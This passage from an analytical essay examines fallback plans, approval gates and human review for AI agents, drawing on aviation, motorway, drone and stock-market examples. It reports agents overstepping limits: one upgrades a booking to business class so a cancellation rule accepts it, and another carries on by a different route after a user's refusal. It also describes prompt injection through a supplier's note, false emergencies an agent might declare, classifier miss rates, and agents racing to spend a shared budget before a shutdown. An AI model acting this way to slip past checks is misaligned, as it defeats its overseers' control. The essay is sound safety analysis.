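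Each branch also needs its own count of rehearsals. If only ten of the 300 rehearsals reached the step that blocks the network, and all ten went cleanly, the upper bound on that step's failure rate is still about 26%. The last branches of a plan are usually rehearsed least, although they run when most other things have already gone wrong.

The bound also doesn't apply to conditions that the team didn't rehearse. A plan that passed 300 rehearsals on a copy with little traffic may still fail on the night of a sale, when traffic is heavy. Similarly, Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that the results of testing a language model hold only for inputs like those tested.

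Testing alone also cannot establish very low failure rates. Commercial aviation requires the worst failures to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this with the 3/*n* rule would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Engineers must therefore combine tests with analysis of how the system works.

### Independent review and recorded assumptions

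Maria Olsen's team wrote the database plan, so if it also reviewed the plan, it would probably overlook the same things again. An outsider should consider the hazards before reading the plan, because reading it first would influence which hazards they think about. The reviewer also has to ask whether the plan is the right one. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which tests whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which tests whether it meets its users' needs. A pause could meet every requirement in the record and still be a poor choice for a shop that takes half its yearly orders that night. New weapons and automatic schemes on electricity grids also go through formal reviews before use.

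Auto GCAS was adopted partly because of an outside review. Shapiro reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, examined that analysis and found that it counted accidents without considering the number of hours flown. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, which was the problem Auto GCAS addressed. The case shows that a review can rescue a good fallback as well as stop a bad one, though Shapiro's account relies heavily on Mapes himself.

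A language model that reviews plans may approve many invalid ones. In an experiment that Samani and Atkeson recount, GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and also judged whether such plans were valid. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones. A reviewer that approves nearly everything provides little protection, though GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may do much better. A conventional program that checked each plan against the rules of the task was much more useful. Only 40 of GPT-4's 100 first attempts were valid, but 88 were valid after it revised its plans using the program's feedback.

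The last step is to write down what the review took for granted. For the database, the list would include the queue's capacity, the highest order rate and the version of the database software. Each assumption needs a test. The monitor can check the queue's free space before the migration starts, which makes enough free space a condition for starting. It cannot check whether the night desk will wake Olsen, so the team has to rehearse that and record the date of each rehearsal.

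### Soteria and plans written by a model

In these examples, people write the plan and have time to check it. An AI agent often writes a new plan for each task, and no person could review them all. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically checks each plan against rules people have approved, before the agent uses any tool, so people don't have to approve each plan.

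Setting up the plan check takes a few hours for each type of work. A language model translates a written policy into logical formulas, and people correct them. For example, one airline rule allows an agent to cancel a booking only after a check has confirmed that none of its flights has been flown. Every tool also gets a contract that states what must be true before the agent uses it and what will be true afterwards.

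The agent writes its plan in a small formal language, as a set of steps joined by conditions. An automated theorem prover then checks that every tool call satisfies its contract, that the plan never reaches a point where no next step is possible, and that every route through the plan obeys the policy. If the plan fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules and blocks any that would break one. The agent can then look for another route in the plan.

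The researchers compared Soteria with four alternatives on 207 tasks, using four language models. Soteria broke none of the encoded rules in any of the main tests. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the four models. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Number | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
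| Airline bookings | 50 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 114 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal (Toolathlon) | 43 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The gain was smaller in a repeat of the airline test that used GPT-5.4-mini, five runs and fewer planning attempts. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and the best alternative on 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

Checking plans in advance improved compliance less than the abstract might suggest. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini kept all the rules in 74% of cases with an unchecked plan and in 80% with one checked by the prover. Reaching 100% required the monitor as well, because an agent can depart from a correct plan. Soteria's stricter mode suits a fallback better because it permits only the steps in a fully verified plan, but the main results come from the looser mode.

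The perfect compliance score also follows largely from the design, because the monitor blocks whatever the formulas forbid and the researchers count violations of those same formulas. Breaking a rule that no formula covers would not lower the score. There were 98 formulas, and the researchers corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

In one of the paper's own examples, an unprotected agent was trying to cancel a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation, so it upgraded the booking to business class, which made it eligible. The published formula for cancellations accepts any booking that the agent has looked up and found to be in business class. Unless another rule prevented the upgrade, an agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again and pass the check.

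Soteria would also have trouble with parts of the database plan. It accepts only plans without loops, so the instruction to work through the phone list and "start again" would have to become a fixed number of rounds or move into a tool. Its proofs also assume that the tool contracts are accurate. Soteria aborts if a tool's result contradicts its contract, but the read-only command might return "success" while old connections continued to write, in which case the pause would fail even though the proof was valid.

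### Why computers are harder than aircraft

Physics makes proofs about aircraft easier. A few numbers, such as position, speed and attitude, describe most of what matters for avoiding the ground, and engineers know the equations that connect them. A small error in altitude usually leads to a small error in the predicted path, so a safety margin can cover it. The terrain hardly changes, and Auto GCAS on the F-16 needs only one manoeuvre, which engineers could test thoroughly in advance.

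An agent with a command line works in a much less regular environment. One wrong character in a configuration file can take down a whole service, so even small errors aren't necessarily safe. The relevant state includes other companies' software, which may change without notice. There may also be no useful limit on how fast damage can happen. An aircraft takes seconds to fall a few thousand feet, so a monitor can track its descent, but the deletion at PocketOS involved no gradual decline to detect.

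A safe state is harder to find for an AI agent than for a car or an aircraft. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle at a safe height, but a half-converted database has no equivalent safe state because customers and scheduled programs keep using it. Attackers are a further problem because, unlike the terrain an aircraft must avoid, they can study a trigger and stay just below its threshold.

Proving that a fallback is safe is difficult even for machines that equations describe well. The usual methods for calculating recoverable states do not scale well to complex systems, and their results hold only as far as the model matches reality. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of those states as the main constraint on safe switching in Simplex. For machines that contain learned components, *Assuring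 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that complete verification of realistic systems is still not possible. It recommends a Simplex-style backup because neither testing nor proof can guarantee that a system will encounter only the behaviour its designers anticipated.

A reviewer can still restrict part of the agent's environment enough to analyse it. Nobody can prove what an agent will try to buy, but a cloud provider can refuse to rent it more than $100 worth of computers a minute. The spending rate in the earlier example then has a fixed maximum, and a trigger at $4,500 works whatever the model does, as long as the monitor and the shutdown run within their expected times. The trigger is no longer reliable if the agent can open a second account, so the reviewer has to check that too.

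## What must be true before a plan may run without fresh approval?

A plan that has passed review can still run on a false alarm, or start when an engineer is about to respond. To prevent this, certain conditions, called gates, must be met before the plan runs. The usual gates are that a second source confirms the hazard, there is too little time to ask for approval, nobody who could approve is reachable, the action stays within its limits, and people can reverse the result.

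### Who judges the gates

The agent should not decide alone whether these conditions are met, because an agent that reports its own emergency can grant itself authority. Under a rule such as "pause writes in an emergency if nobody answers", it would only have to declare an emergency and page the wrong number. This could happen by accident if the agent misread an error message, or an attacker could cause it by planting a false error message in a log that the agent reads.

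Claude Code's approval check, a separate model that Anthropic calls a classifier, reduces this risk by using only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and everything the tools returned, since a file or web page could contain hostile instructions. When the engineers tried leaving both in, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had wanted. Without them, however, it sometimes can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

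A monitor for a fallback plan needs evidence from the system, but it can collect that evidence without going through the agent. The database monitor, for example, counts the mismatched orders itself.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes combining such evidence into a confidence rating, which would determine whether the system proceeds, proceeds with a warning, retries, uses a fallback, calls a person or stops. The rating would draw on more than the model's own estimate of its chances. It could also include how fresh the data is, how reliable the model's estimates have been and whether the results passed validation. The paper leaves the method of combining these measures to a later document.

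### What each gate has to establish

To confirm a hazard in the database, the monitor could use the warehouse's system to check whether recent orders match their customers, because that system keeps its own records.

The time gate compares how long a person needs to respond with how long the fallback will still work. An agent can create a shortage of time by spending an hour on retries before calling anyone. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) guards against this in cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h. When a handover can be planned, for instance at an exit, the car must request it early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver did nothing. The database plan follows the same principle by having its monitor page the engineer as soon as the trigger fires.

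The same regulation sets a strict test of whether a person is available. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver fails this test, the car gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, asks the driver to take over. The database monitor has much weaker evidence, because an engineer who doesn't answer a page may be asleep or may be too busy repairing the database to reply. Before it pauses anything, the monitor could check whether the engineer has logged in.

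The limits gate is simple when the limit is an amount of money or a list of databases, but harder when it depends on what someone meant. Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. A fallback plan avoids most of this difficulty by naming the exact command.

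Some limits should hold in every emergency. Anthropic has added "hard denies" to Claude Code for actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A person who wants such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command by hand. The database plan's ban on restoring snapshots should work the same way.

People can decide beforehand whether an action is reversible in principle, but the monitor has to check whether it is reversible when the plan is triggered. For example, a restore is reversible only if there is enough free disk space for the copy needed to undo it.

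### A rule for when to act without asking

The gates don't establish how sure the monitor must be before it acts. That depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let

- *p* be the chance that the alarm is true,
- *L* the loss from waiting for a person when it is true,
- *C* the cost of running the plan needlessly, and
- *r* the chance that a person, if asked, would stop a needless run.

A monitor that acts without asking avoids *L*, but it incurs *C* whenever the alarm is false. Its average cost is

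(1 − p)·C

A monitor that asks first incurs *L* whenever the alarm is true. When the alarm is false, it incurs *C* only if the person wrongly lets the plan run. Its average cost is

p·L + (1 − p)·(1 − r)·C

Acting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second. Subtracting (1 − p)·(1 − r)·C from both leaves the rule:

**p·L > (1 − p)·r·C**

The left side is the average loss that asking causes, and the right side is the average loss it prevents. Asking prevents loss only because the person can stop needless runs.

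For simplicity, the rule assumes that the person approves the plan in every real emergency, that the plan then works, and that *L* and *C* are known. It also treats one loss of $200,000 as no worse than a hundred losses of $2,000, which is wrong for a company that the larger loss would bankrupt.

A more serious problem is that the rule compares acting only with asking and leaves out the option of never running the plan. If people approve everything, *r* is zero, and the rule favours even a very destructive plan, because asking adds nothing except delay. This is a realistic worry, given that the paid testers in Anthropic's 2026 study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The plan should therefore also be better than doing nothing. If *N* is the loss when the plan never runs in a real emergency, that requires

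p·N > (1 − p)·C

People should estimate these amounts when they approve the plan, and the monitor should not change them during the emergency. An agent that could estimate *L* for itself could justify almost anything by predicting a large enough disaster.

### The database in numbers

Suppose that one migration in 1,000 really corrupts orders. A detector raises the alarm in 99% of those cases and in 1% of sound migrations. In 100,000 migrations, there would be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so

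p = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The detector is right 99% of the time, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false because sound migrations are far more common than bad ones.

Waiting for a person during real corruption costs $50,000. A needless pause costs $2,000, assuming most customers come back later. A needless restore costs $200,000, because at 30 orders a minute it would wipe out about 2,400 good orders placed since 02:00. A person would stop four in five needless runs, so *r* is 0.8.

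| Evidence | Action | p·L | (1 − p)·r·C | Act without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, p ≈ 9% | Pause | $4,508 | $1,456 | Yes |
| One detector, p ≈ 9% | Restore | $4,508 | $145,574 | No |
| Two of three detectors, p ≈ 77% | Restore | $38,527 | $36,714 | Yes, narrowly |

On the evidence of a single alarm, the pause passes easily and the restore fails by a factor of about 32. We don't need to know exactly how often migrations go wrong to reach these results. The pause passes if at least one migration in about 3,100 corrupts orders, while the restore would pass only if at least one in 32 did.

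The detector's error rate matters more, and it has to be calculated for the whole night. If the detector took a reading every minute from 02:00 to 06:00, and each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound migration would have a 91% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Then *p* would be about 0.1%, and even the pause would fail.

### Why three detectors may not be enough

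In the table's last row, the monitor acts only when at least two of three detectors raise the alarm. Each detector has the same error rates as before. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two raise a false alarm is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that at least two detect real corruption is 99.97%. Together these figures raise *p* to about 77%, and the restore passes.

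Requiring both of two detectors to fire would raise *p* further, to about 91%. But this would miss about 2% of real faults, compared with 0.03% for two out of three, and one broken detector could keep the gate closed. Claude Code's classifier has a similar trade-off. According to Anthropic, a fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. The software blocks an action only if a slower second stage also flags it, which reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

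The restore's narrow pass is not reassuring, because it assumes that a person would let one in five needless restores go ahead. If that person stopped 85% of them, the restore would not pass. The restore is also worse than doing nothing unless *N* is more than about $59,600.

It is also doubtful that the detectors are independent, since all three would probably read the same database and the same dummy customers could mislead them all. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that set off all three, *p* would fall from 77% to about 45%. The restore would fail even if only one false alarm in 500 had such a cause.

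Three language models might be no more independent. If copies of Claude Code's classifier missed actions independently, a two-of-three vote among them would reduce the miss rate from 17% to about 8%. But most of the misses Anthropic examined came from the same mistake about consent, so the copies would tend to miss the same actions. A vote among different models would help only if they made different mistakes.

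Pausing first removes most of the need to pre-authorise the restore, because the damage stops spreading once writes stop, and waiting for a person then costs much less. If *L* fell to $5,000, the restore would pass only if *p* were above 97%. The engineer could also use the time to examine the records, or to copy the orders placed since 02:00 before restoring. A hospital that couldn't leave its records read-only would be a harder case, because waiting would still be expensive after the pause.

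### What silence means

If the monitor requests approval and gets no reply, the engineer may be asleep or still deciding, or the message may not have arrived. Someone else may also have blocked communication, as when an enemy jams the link to a weapon. None of these is a decision to approve or refuse, so the plan must specify in advance whether silence means refuse, proceed or move to a safe state.

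Refusal suits actions that can wait, such as most purchases, but in an emergency it makes *L* much larger. If silence means proceed, as in a veto window, *r* is zero when nobody is watching. Moving to a safe state is often better because it limits the damage and leaves the larger decision to a person. The database plan does this by pausing writes without restoring anything.

Claude Code mostly treats no answer as a refusal. After three consecutive blocked actions, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approvals so that a person decides. If there is nobody to ask, it ends the process.

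If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, the chance of three independent wrongful blocks in a row is about one in 16 million, although an agent that retries the same harmless command could produce them much more easily. The limit of twenty total blocks catches agents that alternate between allowed and forbidden actions. At the same error rate, a well-behaved agent would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions on average.

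The limits cannot stop a dangerous action that the classifier fails to recognise. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on only 52 real cases. At that rate, an agent that tried three dangerous actions would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors were independent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which requires a reviewer to be available.

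Under Regulation 157, a car driving itself on a motorway first asks the driver to take over, using a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and keeps driving while it waits. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in the safest place it can reach. It may begin the manoeuvre at once if the car or its automated system has a severe failure, but otherwise it must wait at least ten seconds after the request.

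At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed would travel about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, would take another 160 metres. The wait is acceptable only because the automated system can still drive. It may not be able to after a severe failure, so the regulation lets the car skip the wait.

The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, its hazard lights stay on and it must not move off without a person's input. The automated system stays off until someone restarts the engine. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

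A drone often can't stop where it is, so its plan for losing contact has to cover the rest of the flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) defines a lost link as the failure of either the channel that carries commands to the aircraft or the one that returns its status. The aircraft then follows a procedure stored with its flight plan, and many drones alert air traffic control to the lost link by transmitting the code 7400. The procedure should include at least a route, altitudes, places to circle and communications arrangements. It should also name points at which to end the flight deliberately if recovery isn't feasible.

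Air traffic controllers look up the procedure in the documents that authorised the flight and coordinate with others so that the drone can follow it. If the drone departs from the procedure, they follow their emergency rules. According to the FAA's *Notice JO 7110.724* (2016), the agency cancelled the temporary notice in April 2017 after adding its contents to the controllers' standing order. Such procedures will matter more if drones routinely fly beyond their pilots' sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue its final rule for those flights.

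The NASA paper *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* adds that a drone that has lost its control link must be predictable to other traffic. Its procedure must also work in varied situations and end in a safe landing even if the weather changes. Predictability helps controllers move other aircraft out of the way. In a stock market, however, advance knowledge of an automatic response may do harm.

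### When people can see the trigger coming

In January 2016, China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker, a pre-authorised plan to halt trading. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index that represents about 70% of the Chinese market's value. A 5% move from the index's previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index had fallen 5% by 13:12. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 13:33 the index had fallen 7%. On 7 January, the 5% halt came at 9:42 and the 7% halt at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day, after only four trading days.

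Many people believe that the breaker hastened the falls it was meant to interrupt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it can happen without panic. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that investors who can't trade during a halt have to keep shares that may lose value. As a halt approaches, some sell early to avoid this, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt even closer.

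In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derived this effect from a mathematical model and found supporting evidence in trading of futures on the S&P 500, a US share index, from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold for a halt, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This evidence doesn't depend on the few days when a halt occurred.

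The Chinese evidence is more mixed. Jian and colleagues used second-by-second data on index futures and found that, near the threshold, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely. Closeness to the threshold did not predict jumps in a comparison period when the index moved far enough to trigger a breaker but none was in place. One of the researchers works for the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's research institute, and the sample is small, covering four trading days.

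Other studies of the episode also suggest the breaker did some harm. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that had reached their price ceilings. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the process by which trading settles on a price. However, researchers disagree about whether China had a magnet effect at all, and studies of other markets also conflict.

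Investors had another reason to sell that week. After a crash in 2015, regulators had temporarily banned shareholders with more than 5% of a company from selling their stakes. The ban was due to expire on 8 January, and some analysts expected sales of more than a trillion yuan, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Jian and colleagues saw no major economic news in those four days, but the approaching end of the ban could have encouraged selling anyway.

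Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that the regulator also accepted that the breaker had amplified volatility. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, since the breaker probably made sudden falls more likely near its thresholds, but nobody has shown that it caused the wider slump.

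The thresholds may have been part of the problem. China's were only two percentage points apart, so a market that reopened after the first halt was already close to the second. American halts come at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, the US market reached the first threshold four times in ten days but never the second. The two markets differ in many other ways, but Chen also advises setting wider thresholds for markets that normally move a lot, and using more direct evidence of disorderly trading than price alone. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

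The database trigger doesn't have this problem as long as nobody can gain by acting before the pause, but AI agents that share a budget might. Suppose several agents rent computers from the same $5,000 allowance, and each has been told that a monitor will shut everything down when spending reaches $4,500. An agent with an unfinished task has a reason to rent more computers before the others use up the money, which makes the shutdown come sooner. The company could keep the threshold secret, but then nobody could plan around the shutdown. Giving each agent its own allowance would remove the reason to rent early.

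## How well do people decide when they are asked on the spot?

The restore calculation assumed that an engineer asked about a needless restore would stop it 80% of the time. If people do much worse, fresh approval protects less than it appears to, and a plan someone approved calmly beforehand looks better. In recent experiments, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the actions they should have stopped, depending on who they were, what they saw and how often they had to decide.

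### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

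The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

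| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so these commands were apparently harder for people to catch too.

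With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way. The study's set-up raises bigger doubts. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to refuse a destructive command if they thought the environment was disposable. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands were refused in the study, although a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

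Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%. A tester who approves everything quickly will get through more prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented in the longest sessions. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### What users approve in their own work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence of how well they judge, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

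Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

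Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically reviewed ones.

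These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both groups had the same number of harmful sessions. For example, if each group had 60 harmful sessions but the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 automatic ones, the percentages would be the same as Anthropic's. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the type of work. The gap is consistent with the tester study but would be weak evidence without it.

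### Do people review plans more carefully?

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. One of several possible explanations is that people think harder when they review the whole job before it starts, which would support moving approval earlier.

A plan contains more to object to than a single command does. If a plan has 16 steps and each has an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, people will reject about 39% of plans without being any more careful. Many of the objections may also be unrelated to safety. A user might reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library or because they have thought of something better, and asking for a new plan takes little effort before the work has begun.

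Plans are also easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agent products ask for approval and finds that plans are among the most informative methods, while most prompts in everyday use show only a raw command on one line. If this explains the difference, more informative prompts might help as much as asking earlier.

The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, since they could hardly object so often otherwise, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. A test of that would hide the same dangerous action in a plan and in a single prompt and compare how often people caught it.

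Some designers already ask for approval in advance. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that asks a scientist once to approve a whole series of experiments, including the samples it may use, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. Software checks a custom method against the instrument's requirements before the scientist sees it, and checks every later submission against what the scientist approved. The scientist makes one substantial decision instead of many small ones, but a careless approval would cover the whole series.

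### Fatigue, misplaced trust and slow starts

Hospitals have long had trouble with alarm fatigue. When most alarms from bedside monitors need no action, staff respond more slowly or turn the sound down, and they can miss an alarm that does need action. The database detector could also cause alarm fatigue. If it takes one reading a minute from 02:00 to 06:00, with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would produce at least one false alarm in its 240 readings on about nine nights in ten.

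Software developers may also approve requests because they have a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One of the interviewees refused several requests, but the agent then carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

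Fatigue explains only part of the failure in Anthropic's study, because testers still approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking for evidence against it, can affect people who aren't tired. The testers may also not have understood the commands, or not have cared what happened in a test environment. The study can't separate these causes.

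People also need time to work out what is going on. In driving simulators, most drivers can take the wheel within a few seconds of being asked, though they tend to take longer if they have been reading or using a phone. But they can grip the wheel before they understand the traffic, so a fast takeover may still go badly.

The database plan has this kind of flaw. Its monitor takes no further action once someone acknowledges the page, so an engineer who taps "acknowledge" at 03:12 and falls asleep again would cancel the pause, and the damage would continue. A safer plan would postpone the pause by five minutes after an acknowledgement, which would expose about 150 more orders. It would cancel the pause only if the engineer had looked at the readings and decided against it.

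### Consent before an action, or a chance to veto it?

Researchers have compared veto windows with consent mainly in simulations of military drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 12 participants each supervised four drones that had to destroy a list of targets. In one version, the computer armed and fired the weapons and gave the participant up to 30 seconds to veto each action. In the other three versions, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, with different amounts of help from the display.

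Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list, and the participant had to stop the attack on it. People with the veto version had more time to watch the screens and seemed to understand the current situation best, but they destroyed more wrong targets than people with the two intermediate versions. The researchers saw this as a sign of automation bias, since participants seemed content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated list.

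That evidence is thin, because only three people used each version, participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in total, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. People with the least automated version also made more of these mistakes than those with the intermediate ones. Workload had a clearer effect, as seven of the eight mistakes came in the busier sessions. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that the veto version performed best on several measures, although more friendly targets were destroyed with it. A veto window may therefore improve ordinary performance while making rare, serious errors more likely.

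Other drone experiments had mixed results. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2002 simulation in which operators did better when the computer waited for their consent than when they had a veto or did everything by hand. According to Cummings and Mitchell, a follow-up study found no such difference.

People who use AI agents may be moving on their own from approving actions to vetoing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Interrupting works only if the action is slow or reversible, and the nine-second deletion at PocketOS was neither. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests giving users a short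 countdown in which to cancel reversible actions, but does not test one.

### Rare requests, presented well

Defenders of fresh approval can reply that these results come from bad conditions, and that a trained person who gets one clear request a month might do far better than a tester answering their fiftieth prompt. There is better evidence that clear requests improve decisions than that infrequent requests do.

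*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the presentation matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

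Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
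| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points better than the log to four points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven malicious requests out of 30 with both fuller displays.

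The best display took about twice as long to use as the ordinary prompt. Reading 100 requests would take 55 minutes instead of 27, so few people would keep using it unless requests were rare. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which probably kept them alert. Even with the plainest display, they refused 45% of the malicious requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study, although the people and tasks were also different.

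Cutting the number of requests doesn't seem to be enough to make people decide well. In the study of user-written permission rules, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. For another group, a model allowed routine actions and left ten requests, including all seven excessive ones. That group blocked 53.9%. People who wrote standing rules saw 10.9 requests on average and blocked 39.6% of the excessive actions (97 of 245).

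However, even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and nobody was spending real money. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, in which case approving it was not a mistake. The group with standing rules is also hard to compare with the others, because its members saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them.

People seem willing to answer a few well-timed requests. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. A few checks along the way reduced task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether well-timed checks help people catch dangerous actions.

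None of these experiments combined rare requests and a clear display with a reviewer who had rehearsed the decision, as plant operators and military crews do. An engineer who had practised the database plan and could see examples of the mismatched orders might do better than any of these groups. The request should also show whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts.

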